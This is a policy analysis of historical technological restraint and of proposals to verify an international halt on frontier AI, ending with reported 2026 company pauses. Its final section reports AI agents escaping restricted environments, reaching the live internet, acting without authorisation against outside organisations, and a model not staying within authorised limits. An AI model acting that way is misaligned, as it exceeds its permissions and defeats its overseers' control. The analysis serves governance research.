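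In a human challenge trial, researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately infect them, which shows much sooner whether the vaccine works. American medical researchers first need approval from an ethics committee called an institutional review board. AI Impacts (2023) estimates that challenge trials could have brought Covid-19 vaccines forward by two months, saving the United States $0.8–1.8 trillion and about 100,000 lives. A second method in the same study gives only 20,000 lives. The two-month estimate looks optimistic because it assumes that researchers could have finished preparing by July 2020. The shortest preparation time mentioned in the study is eight months, which would have lasted from March 2020 until November, when the ordinary trials were ending. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* reports a different estimate, of one to eight months saved.

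The review boards could resist pressure to approve studies because they had little to gain from approving them. A board is blamed for approving a harmful study but gets little credit for approving a successful one, and nobody holds it responsible for the lives that a rejected study would have saved. A restraint will probably last longer if the people who decide on it don't share in the profits.

Rick Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, thinks the biggest reason to doubt these cases is that it isn't clear who could have captured the value, so the temptation may have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. Heninger thinks Pfizer or Moderna could have made billions more by finishing their vaccines two months earlier, but Korzekwa is unsure, since people would still have wanted them two months later. The three cases are therefore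 good evidence that societies will give up enormous benefits, but rather weak evidence that companies will do the same with enormous profits.

### The recombinant-DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another. Some worried about what they might create, and in 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking colleagues to stop two kinds of experiment. According to *Trust in Science*, one kind would have inserted genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance into DNA that copies itself, and the other would have inserted DNA from cancer-causing and other animal viruses. The moratorium was voluntary and was to last until an international conference had assessed the risks.

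That conference met at Asilomar in California on 24–27 February 1975, so the complete stop lasted well under a year. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, the participants replaced it with the principle that the strength of containment should match an experiment's estimated risk. American guidelines based on their recommendations followed in July 1976. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Berg's recollection that, in the 33 years after the conference, none of the countless experiments had endangered public health. That record alone doesn't show whether the precautions worked or the experiments were never very dangerous.

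The biologists lost some time and perhaps some grants by stopping. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts that Francis Black of Yale had argued against precautions at an earlier meeting because they would delay a cure for cancer. But nobody lost a market, because there wasn't one yet. Genentech, the company that would use the technique to make human insulin, opened in 1976, after the moratorium had ended. Only a small group of scientists, most of whom knew each other, had to agree to stop, and they had set a condition for starting again. AI developers could fairly easily set such a condition for a pause, but it is too late for them to stop before their field becomes commercial.

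### Human cloning

In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Calls for regulation followed at once. *The global governance of human cloning* distinguishes reproductive cloning, in which a woman carries the cloned embryo, from research cloning, in which scientists take stem cells from it. Governments disagreed about research cloning, and *Variations and voids* shows that their laws varied a good deal by 2004. A Canadian senator quoted in that paper said that most countries with recent laws on cloning had banned both kinds. Britain, however, had just granted a licence for research cloning.

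There is still no binding worldwide ban on reproductive cloning. The United Nations adopted a declaration against it on 8 March 2005, but *Legal, ethical and moral dilemma of human cloning* points out that the vote was divided and that countries have no legal duty to comply. Yet national laws, public revulsion and the danger to the child have been enough to prevent it, and in almost thirty years nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned child.

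Abstaining from cloning required little sacrifice, though. Some infertile couples might have wanted a cloned child, but most had other treatments available, and no army or industry was waiting for the technique. Cloning is therefore good evidence that restraint can last for decades without a binding treaty, as long as few people badly want the technology. Genetic modification of human embryos is also known as a case of restraint, but that restraint has already failed once. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* mentions the Chinese researcher who modified human embryos before the authorities arrested him. His arrest may have deterred others, but it came after the first gene-edited babies were born.

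### Nuclear weapons

Scientists tried to hold back nuclear weapons before anyone knew how to build them. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues in several countries to keep their results on nuclear fission secret from Germany, but a French team published anyway. The United States then set out to build the bomb for fear that Germany would get it first. By late 1944 the Allies had good evidence that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, yet Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the project on grounds of conscience. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a developer that sees its rival stop may stop as well, but the United States carried on after seeing that Germany was out of the race.

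In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. America would have surrendered its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude from this that rivals will not regard an AI plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

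Attempts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have gone much better. Maas counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, about a quarter of that number. Sweden was capable of building them by the late 1950s but formally gave up in 1968. Harrison attributes this to the cost, doubts about whether a small arsenal would deter anyone, and a change in public opinion that threatened to split the ruling party. Kazakhstan inherited a large Soviet arsenal in 1991 and gave it up by 1995, with American money and technical help.

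Abstaining from a technology can have serious consequences. Ukraine and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on their territory at about the same time, and Russia has since invaded Ukraine. Ukraine never had full control of the weapons, so it is hard to say whether keeping them would have prevented the invasion, but other governments will have noticed the sequence of events.

An abstention rate of three in four limited the number of nuclear powers but did not prevent the weapon from being built. If 30 states each decided independently and had a 75 per cent chance of abstaining, the chance that all of them would abstain would be about one in 5,600. With five developers, it would be about one in four. Real decisions aren't independent, because states watch each other and sign treaties, and a treaty helps by making each state's abstention depend on the others'. Still, anyone who cites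 the abandoned programmes as a precedent for halting AI needs to say whether the halt would fail if one developer carried on.

Limits on the states that kept their weapons are now breaking down. Uppsala University (2026) counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, the last treaty to cap American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. The two countries now have no agreed limits for the first time in more than 50 years, according to a paper for the think tank Chatham House (Messmer, 2026). China's arsenal is estimated to have doubled between 2020 and 2025. The limits lasted for decades but depended on relations between governments, which later deteriorated.

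### The secret Soviet bioweapons programme

Shulman and Larks disagreed about what a rival does when one country stops first, and biological weapons are the closest historical match to that question. Joy took his model of relinquishment from President Richard Nixon's decision in 1969 to end the American offensive programme. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force on 26 March 1975 (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*) and banned such weapons for every country that joined. The Soviet Union signed the convention but continued to develop biological weapons in secret.

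The Biological Weapons Convention included no inspections, so cheating was easy. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government did not admit to the biological weapons programme until 1992.

The ban survived the Soviet cheating. The United States suspected a violation from 1980 onwards but did not restart its own offensive programme, and today no country openly has one. The United States could hold back because its nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. A government that gave up advanced AI might have no comparable protection, and would find it harder to stay calm about a rival's secret project. The Soviet case therefore gives some support to each side, since a ban can survive a large violation but the violator may still end up with what the ban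 was meant to prevent.

### Export controls on encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only somebody with the right key can read it. The American government wanted to keep strong encryption away from foreign governments and criminals, so until 1996 it controlled its export under the same rules as weapons. Americans could use any encryption at home, but companies usually had to sell a weakened version abroad.

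An encryption key is a string of ones and zeros, and each extra digit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. The web browser Netscape used 128-digit keys in its American version and effectively 40-digit keys in its export version, which left about a trillion possible keys. In 1995 a French researcher used idle computers to break one of the export keys in eight days. Foreign customers could see that the American product was insecure, and foreign companies were free to sell them a better one.

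The export controls on encryption were also hard to enforce. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a strong encryption program called PGP, which soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years before dropping the case. His supporters also published the program's code as a book, since the export rules did not cover books. In 1993 the government tried a compromise, an encryption chip whose keys officials could obtain, but hardly anyone wanted it. In 2000 the government dropped most of the remaining restrictions on commercial products.

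The export controls on encryption cost American software companies sales and left ordinary users less secure. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites and browsers into using the old weak keys. The controls probably delayed the spread of strong encryption by some years. They collapsed because encryption software was useful, anyone could copy it for free, a single programmer could write it, and few people outside the security services were afraid of it.

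A finished AI model is also software and just as easy to copy, so a developer that releases a model's weights cannot expect to recall them. But Zimmermann wrote PGP on his own, and nobody can train a frontier model alone. The encryption controls therefore closely resemble attempts to stop AI models from spreading, but not attempts to stop companies from making the next generation.

### What the record leaves out

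Maas argues that people underestimate how common technological restraint has been because technologies that nobody built leave few traces. In his view, people remember the atomic bomb but mostly overlook the weapons that governments decided against. He also thinks people are too quick to dismiss cases of restraint by saying that the technology would never have worked.

Some technologies were abandoned for practical reasons rather than out of restraint. Maas's list includes nuclear-powered aircraft, but they were expensive and dangerous, and ordinary aircraft did the job. He also suggests that electric cars lost out in the early twentieth century because drivers saw petrol cars as more masculine, but the weak batteries of the time seem a much better explanation. Counting every abandoned idea as restraint makes restraint look more common than it was.

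Successful cheating also leaves few traces. The world learned the full extent of the Soviet programme only because scientists defected and the state collapsed. A smaller programme in a more stable country might have stayed secret, so some bans that appear to have held may have been broken.

These cases can't be used to work out how often restraint succeeds. AI Impacts searched for technologies that people resisted, so its cases can't be used to estimate how many they failed to resist. Maas's list has the same limitation, and he describes his ratings of how strong each restraint was, and how well it transfers to AI, as subjective. Barnett and colleagues picked their failures just as selectively. Calculating a success rate would require a sample chosen without knowing the outcomes, such as every technology that prominent scientists called both valuable and dangerous in a given decade, and nobody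 has compiled one.

The cases still refute the claim that delay is always futile. Restraint on cloning has lasted thirty years, and Americans built far fewer reactors after 1978 than they would have otherwise. An argument for strong inevitability therefore needs reasons specific to AI, because it can't rest on a general law of technology. The cases barely test weak inevitability, because the history is too short. Heninger says that most of his evidence is for pauses of about 50 years, and that we can infer much less from it about pauses of a thousand years.

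### How AI compares with the cases

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, was more pessimistic in his book *The Coming Wave*. As Harrison summarises it, Suleyman compares AI to other general-purpose technologies, such as printing, and finds that nobody has ever contained one permanently. The Ottoman Empire had no printing press until 1727 and Japan shut out the world for almost 300 years, but both eventually gave way. Harrison replies that even a short delay might be vital, and that individual tinkerers developed most of those technologies, whereas a few very large companies build frontier AI. He prefers to compare AI with technologies that had similar forces behind them and similar reasons for restraint.

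The table does this for the cases above. The entries are rough judgements, and the last column shows whether one failure by one developer anywhere could cause a worldwide disaster.

| Technology | Immediate profit | Substitutes | Possible developers | Visible facilities | Public aversion | Is one failure enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | Little | Cutting emissions | Large countries | Yes, at full scale | Strong among activists | Possibly |
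| Nuclear power | Slow to arrive | Coal, gas, wind, solar | Dozens of countries | Yes | Strong in some countries | No |
| Challenge trials | Uncertain | Ordinary trials | A few drug companies | Partly | Mixed | No |
| Recombinant DNA in 1974 | None yet | Few | A small group of laboratories | No | Some | Some feared so |
| Human cloning | Little | Other fertility treatment | Many laboratories | No | Very strong | No |
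| Nuclear weapons | None, but great military value | Protection by a nuclear ally | Dozens of states | Mostly | Strong | Yes, if it starts a large war |
| Biological weapons | None | Nuclear weapons | Many states | No | Very strong | Possibly |
| Strong encryption | High | None | Any good programmer | No | Very little | No |
| Frontier AI | High | Human labour, for much of the work | A handful of companies | Yes, but their purpose is hard to see | Growing, alongside heavy use | Disputed |

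AI seems to differ most from the technologies that people restrained in how soon it can make a profit. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argued that a company can train and release an AI system within a year and probably break even a few years later, so politicians will be less willing to regulate AI than they were to regulate nuclear power. Heninger had already replied in the essay that politicians can't tell whether the promised gains are real, because every new technology comes with similar promises. That reply was more persuasive in 2023 than it is now that many voters and companies use AI every day.

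Heninger points out that at several stages of the AI supply chain, only one or a few companies can do cutting-edge work, so fewer people would have to agree to a halt than in most of the other cases. But AI development may be hard to detect. Korzekwa observes that anyone can tell when somebody is building a nuclear power plant, while a data centre that is training an AI may look just like one that is updating a search engine.

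Public aversion could change faster than anything else in the table. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, was written by campaigners for a halt. It concedes that people associate nuclear power with bombs that levelled cities and AI with helpful chatbots, but argues that they would accept a ban once they understood the danger. That may be true, but the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima did much to turn people against nuclear power. A movement to halt AI would have to succeed before an accident on that scale, or hope to survive it.

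Maas thinks his cases should make people less pessimistic about restraining AI, but not optimistic. He thinks past restraint was easier when a technology needed long development with an uncertain payoff and had no profitable uses along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. In August 2022, he judged that these features were weak or absent for AI, and that AI also lacked many of the features that had made coordinated weapons bans possible. ChatGPT came out three months later, and AI has had profitable uses at every stage since.

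Korzekwa also argues that partial restraint may do less good for AI than in any of his three cases. For someone worried about nuclear waste, two nuclear plants are about twice as bad as one, so preventing half of them does half as much good as preventing them all. If a single powerful AI system could endanger everyone, preventing half of such systems might achieve very little. Restraint as strong as the world has shown towards nuclear power would then be inadequate, because it stopped Italy from building plants but left France free to build them.

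## Engineering studies of whether a halt could be enforced

If one developer can defeat a halt by carrying on, enforcers must control something every developer needs. Engineering studies concentrate on compute because AI chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, developers need thousands of them to train a frontier model, and very few companies can make them. Enforcers can't rely on controlling ideas or training data, since anyone can copy ideas and much of the data is on the internet.

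In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present a detailed draft treaty with a commentary on each article. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, and want a halt because they think superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, could wipe out humanity. According to their figures for 2025, NVIDIA designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Probably only two or three factories run the process used to make most AI chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate the market for the special memory that AI chips need. China, the main exception, is developing its own supply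 chain and already makes some notable AI chips.

Large sites are also hard to hide. An H100, the NVIDIA chip that these studies use as a unit of computing power, draws 700 watts, so a data centre with 100,000 of them needs 70 megawatts for the chips alone. The power lines for such loads are visible in public satellite images. Developers are now planning much bigger sites. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites Epoch AI figures on gigawatt-scale data centres, the fastest of which should take 12 months to build. A gigawatt could run about 1.4 million H100s if none of it went to cooling or other equipment.

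### The draft agreement

Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead a coalition that as many countries as possible would join. Its central rules limit the total compute that a developer may use to train a model:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, training needs approval and monitoring.
- Below 10²² FLOP, developers need no permission.
- Further training of a model that predates the agreement is illegal above 10²³ FLOP.

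The 10²⁴ FLOP limit is below the training compute of several 2025 models. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. Nobody knows how much compute is dangerous either, so they set the limit low.

To train a model in the middle band, a developer would give the code, the data and a compute estimate to a new Coalition Technical Body. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing at the site, and the developer could use only methods from an approved list. The Technical Body could make exceptions, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, for work such as self-driving cars or medical technology.

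Within 120 days, anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100s, or other chips with the same total computing power, would have to have it in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Owners could retain their chips and keep running existing models, but inspectors would have continuous access. If the inspectors couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

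The table shows what a hidden cluster of each size could do. The training times and detection judgements come from Scher and colleagues, and the costs and power are calculated from their per-chip figures.

| H100s | Cost in 2025 | Power for the chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Could others find it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $0.5 million | 11 kilowatts | 2 years | With difficulty |
| 100 | $3 million | 70 kilowatts | 117 days | Increasingly difficult below this size |
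| 1,000 | $31 million | 0.7 megawatts | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | $310 million | 7 megawatts | 28 hours | Probably |
| 100,000 | $3.1 billion | 70 megawatts | 3 hours | Yes |

A rich company could hide 1,000 chips and use them to exceed the 10²⁴ FLOP training limit in under two weeks. That alone would not be catastrophic, because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above that limit by mid-2025. A run a hundred times larger would take the same chips more than three years, which gives whistleblowers and spies much longer to notice. The 10²³ FLOP limit on further training of existing models is easier to evade. A small group could download an open-weight model from before the agreement and train it past that limit in about ten weeks with sixteen undeclared chips.

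The draft also restricts research on better ways of training general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training across many small sites, better methods of making AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work, and serve as auditors inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are essential. They admit that a few people using ordinary computers to work on an entirely different approach to AI might escape notice.

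An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would run the agreement. Either country could veto any decision of the Technical Body. The Council could also order a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, with access within 24 hours, but this would require consensus, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. The draft models these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, although under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes against it. Scher and colleagues rely instead on each government's intelligence services to catch violations by the other, which may work between two superpowers but gives smaller members little protection.

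### States that stay outside

Scher and colleagues think if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but let everyone else continue, they expect the next developer to catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The agreement they propose therefore has to apply to countries that never signed it.

Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making machines to non-members. A non-member could still rent chips inside a member country, under the same monitoring as everyone else. If a country went ahead anyway, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage its computers or bomb its data centres. They would promise in advance not to treat such an attack by another member as aggression, and the Council would review each attack afterwards.

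Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges in 2010 and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. These don't inspire much confidence, because both were attacks on a state without nuclear weapons. The draft gives no reason to think that anyone would bomb a data centre in Russia. It would also be hard to convince the target that the attack was only about AI.

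### What inspectors could check now

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, ask how two governments could check on each other if either might spend billions of dollars on cheating. They judge that governments could start using several fairly simple methods within about a year:

- a register of AI chips and their owners
- inspectors who count the chips in each data centre, with cameras to make sure none leave
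- satellite images of possible data centres
- interviews with engineers
- asylum for people who report violations

They put little trust in satellites alone, which may be unable to tell an AI data centre from an ordinary one, or even from another industrial building. They think searching for hidden data centres might work if only sites with more than about 50,000 chips mattered. A year later, Scher and colleagues thought intelligence services could probably find sites with around 10,000 chips. The approach preferred in the earlier study is to track chips from the factory, since fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones. That would work well for new chips, but millions of older ones are already in use. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China despite American export controls.

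Inspectors who know where a chip is still need to find out what it is computing. Scher and Thiergart suggest that each data centre keep a log of its work and let inspectors repeat a sample of it elsewhere. If the logged jobs account for nearly all the hours the chips ran, too few hours remain for a secret training run. But repeating the work means handing over code and models that a government may count among its most sensitive secrets. The two sides would need a data centre that both trusted not to leak them, and nobody has built one.

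A cruder method avoids that problem. Many chips training one model together have to exchange large numerical updates after each batch of data, while chips running a finished chatbot have to send out little more than text. Inspectors could allow fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips and only very slow connections between groups. The chips could still run chatbots, but they couldn't efficiently take part in a large training run. Inspectors could check the cables and watch them on camera without seeing any code. The method would fail if engineers learned to train models with much less communication, which is an active field of research. It would also hinder legitimate uses such as making video.

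Better hardware could replace many of the inspectors. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chips that prove their location would take two to four years to develop. A secure processor in a tamper-proof box, fitted next to an existing chip to monitor it, might take one or two years to design and another year to manufacture and install. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on the security features needed for remote monitoring, and still expected them to take two to five years. A government that wanted a halt today would probably have to let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

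Both studies concentrate on training because checking what finished models do is much harder. Scher and colleagues thought this was acceptable in August 2025, when existing models didn't clearly seem able to advance AI research much. They warned that if a model could substantially automate that research, a halt would have to control its use as well. AI systems have improved a great deal since then, so the focus on training may already be out of date.

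### Better methods under a fixed cap

A fixed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow more capable models every year as algorithmic efficiency rises. If efficiency triples each year, a developer at the limit has 27 times as much effective compute after three years. If it rises sixfold each year, the developer has 216 times as much.

Scher and colleagues take the threefold estimate of annual efficiency growth from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024). That paper found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of five to fourteen months. Efficiency could therefore have been rising anywhere from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. The threefold estimate mainly covers pretraining, and including the rough threefold gain from post-training raises it to ninefold.

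| Efficiency gain per year | Effective compute after three years | Cap that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 6 times | 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 3-fold | 27 times | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP |
| 5.3-fold | 150 times | 6.8 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| 6-fold | 216 times | 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| 9-fold | 729 times | 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP |

At the threefold rate, a developer obeying the 10²⁴ limit could match DeepSeek-V3 after one year and gpt-oss-120B after about a year and a half. At the sixfold rate, the developer could match them after about seven and eleven months, respectively. The range of estimates is too wide to say how much a fixed cap alone would slow development.

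A shortage of compute for experiments might slow these gains, but the draft would let anyone do unlimited training runs below 10²² FLOP without permission, and researchers can probably test many efficiency ideas at that scale. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Inspectors would have little warning of a jump like that.

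One answer is to lower the cap as methods improve. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that a panel of experts should regularly revise it. The panel could reduce the cap accordingly whenever a model reached some level of performance with less compute than any before it. It could respond only to models it knew about, and only after somebody had trained them. Under the draft treaty, the head of the Technical Body could lower a limit at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it.

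As the cap falls, it soon covers training runs on equipment that inspectors can't monitor. At the sixfold rate, the cap would have to fall below 10²² FLOP within three years, banning runs that had needed no permission at the start. A single H100 could do such a run in under two months. The limit on the size of unmonitored clusters would also have to fall. At the threefold rate, it would drop from 16 chips to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor ordinary people's computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

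They restrict research to avoid this. If the restrictions cut the annual gain to 1.2-fold, for example, effective compute would grow only about 1.7-fold in three years and sixfold in ten. A cap could then last for a decade with a few adjustments. It is unknown whether restrictions could slow progress that much, because nobody has tried to hold back a whole field whose basic methods are already public.

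### What a tighter halt would cost

The draft would bar members from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research and require them to punish people who carried it out. Its broad definition of AI makes it unclear what is prohibited. Scher and colleagues concede that the definition might cover a spellchecker and needs more work. They compare their rules to American law on nuclear secrets, which can make information secret as soon as somebody thinks of it, even outside government. The courts have never settled whether that law violates freedom of speech. It also covers a subject that few people study, whereas millions have taken a machine learning course.

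A government could also use the same inspections, chip registers and interviews to watch its critics. Scher and colleagues accept this danger but think the present course is worse, because whoever first built a controllable superintelligence, possibly fewer than ten people, might gain unrivalled power. This is a serious reply if superintelligence is likely within a decade or so. If it is fifty years away, people would live under the restrictions for decades to guard against a danger that might have been easier to handle later.

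The benefits lost to a halt are just as hard to estimate. The agreement would keep current models in use and allow specialised systems for medicine and science. Some economic gains would continue, because companies are still putting current models to work. But a halt would postpone whatever more capable general models could do, including any cures they might have found, and people who died in the meantime would never benefit. Scher and colleagues also expect costs to industry and financial markets, and acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead. They don't quantify any of these losses. Deciding whether a halt is worthwhile requires weighing the losses against the reduction in risk, and the engineering doesn't determine the size of either.

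### How the agreement would end

Supporters of a halt usually hope to lift it once AI is safe. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting it, including a research field with years of success in making AI systems do what people intend, a consensus that its methods work, and strong controls on misuse. The agreement would have no end date. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable all its large clusters and chip-making machines. It could still be attacked if it then tried to build superintelligence.

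Finke examined the provisions for ending eight earlier agreements on weapons and the environment. All deal mainly with a country that wants to leave early or a term that runs out, and none sets a condition that would show the agreement had achieved its purpose. A condition for relaxing limits on AI should reflect the true level of danger, leave countries some freedom to change their minds, and be easy to check. These aims conflict. A fixed date is easy to check but has no connection to safety, and developers could spend the last year preparing to race. A long period without AI accidents seems more relevant, but someone who wanted the limits to continue could cause one deliberately. A good safety record for weak models would also be little evidence of whether stronger ones are safe.

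Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions. If the members couldn't agree on them by then, they could extend the limits by two years or let the agreement end. A country could withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. The notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement suddenly acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have just enough time to respond.

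This is a pause, and Finke acknowledges that a compute cap wouldn't stop progress even while it lasted. At the threefold rate, five years would multiply the effective compute available under the cap by 243. The short notice period is also a weakness, since a government could prepare in secret and then leave legally within months. Finke accepts a weaker agreement partly because countries may refuse to sign one that they can't leave, and would remove the exit clause if no outsider could catch up. Scher and colleagues instead start from what they think safety requires.

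### Whether governments would agree

These studies are about what governments could detect and prevent if they wanted to, so they can't show that governments will want to. Scher and Thiergart assume worldwide political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to stop. Al Ramiah and colleagues don't assume that political will exists and describe only what a pause would require.

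The studies also depend heavily on one another. Aaron Scher is an author of the two main ones, Finke assumes a compute cap like the one in the draft treaty, and most of the mechanisms that Al Ramiah and colleagues recommend come from Scher and Thiergart. One of those authors also works for PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among four independent assessments would be.

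Good verification could still change what governments want. In the race game with a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, inspections could give each side the trust it needs to halt. They would do much less to persuade a government that thinks the risk is 2 per cent and expects to win. That government would halt only if it feared the penalties for racing, and the other members would have to be willing to impose them.

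Even if the United States and China both wanted a halt, they would have to settle the position in the agreement of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips and which China claims as its territory. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for Taiwan's nuclear power. Taiwan isn't a party to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and accepts international inspections under an agreement that includes the United States. China has tolerated that arrangement for decades, but it might be less willing to accept a similar one for a chip industry that its own economy depends on.

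## What happened when companies and governments tried to slow AI

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter. Its signatories asked all AI developers to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to step in if the developers refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk. No major developer announced a pause, and no government ordered one. Musk launched an AI company, xAI, that July.

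Six months after the letter, GPT-4 was still the best model the public could use, as it might have been if companies had paused. Altman had said in April that OpenAI wasn't yet training a successor to GPT-4, but Google had said in May that it was training a rival, Gemini. Companies release a model months after they start training it, so releases are poor evidence of who has slowed down and when.

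Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that promise in February 2026, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Roussel and colleagues' model predicts much the same behaviour, since a developer can safely wait only if it has a clear lead. In June Anthropic offered to slow down if every rival did too. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, calls this a pledge that Anthropic will never have to keep, because some rival will always refuse. A conditional offer is still sensible in a trust dilemma, but rivals learn little from it because making it requires no sacrifice.

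### The pauses of 2026

By the end of August, both OpenAI and Anthropic had stopped part of their training without waiting for anyone else. The table lists the main pauses and delays of 2026. Nearly all the details come from the companies.

| Company and month | What stopped | For how long | Reason given | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | A break-in by its AI agents, and signs that its next model was dangerously good at hacking | Training resumed with closer monitoring |
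| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | It wanted more evidence that the model would behave as intended | The run went ahead |
| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk training environments and outside tests of hacking ability | Several weeks | Work on alignment and security | Restart date unclear |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days | A research model gained unauthorised internet access | Training resumed on 1 October |
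| OpenAI, September | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Open-ended | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits | Unclear whether or when OpenAI will release it |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, until January | Time to improve security and alignment | Anthropic may extend the delay |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the August measures brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". On 18 August, many computing jobs were still waiting for computers that met the company's new security standard. Its new monitoring system needs about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model use it checks, and this demand will continue long after the pause. However, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports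 that smaller-scale training, other research and work on customer products continued during the pause.

The September pause was broader but shorter. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its own defences during the pause. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that some agents escaped their restricted environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and restarted training after deciding that it had met the condition it had set for itself. METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that evaluate AI safety, had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them that it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the repairs.

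OpenAI stopped twice, although Tan's model implied that smaller disasters would not deter developers. But Tan modelled a catastrophe that affects everyone alike, whereas OpenAI faced trouble of its own. BNN Bloomberg reports that the company has had to inform more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Tan also expected that holding developers accountable for unsafe deployment could slow them down, which fits OpenAI's behaviour rather well.

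### How much time did the pauses cost?

Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports OpenAI's statement that the September pause was a competitive setback. A rough calculation suggests the setback was small. At early-2025 rates, better hardware and methods together were worth about a 40-fold increase in compute each year. At that pace, 11 days of progress are worth an increase of about 12 per cent, and six weeks about 50 per cent. GPT-4, by comparison, took at least 100,000 times as much effective compute as GPT-2. These percentages are too high for the 2026 pauses because they apply to a company that stops all its work, but they could be too low if AI development has sped up since 2025.

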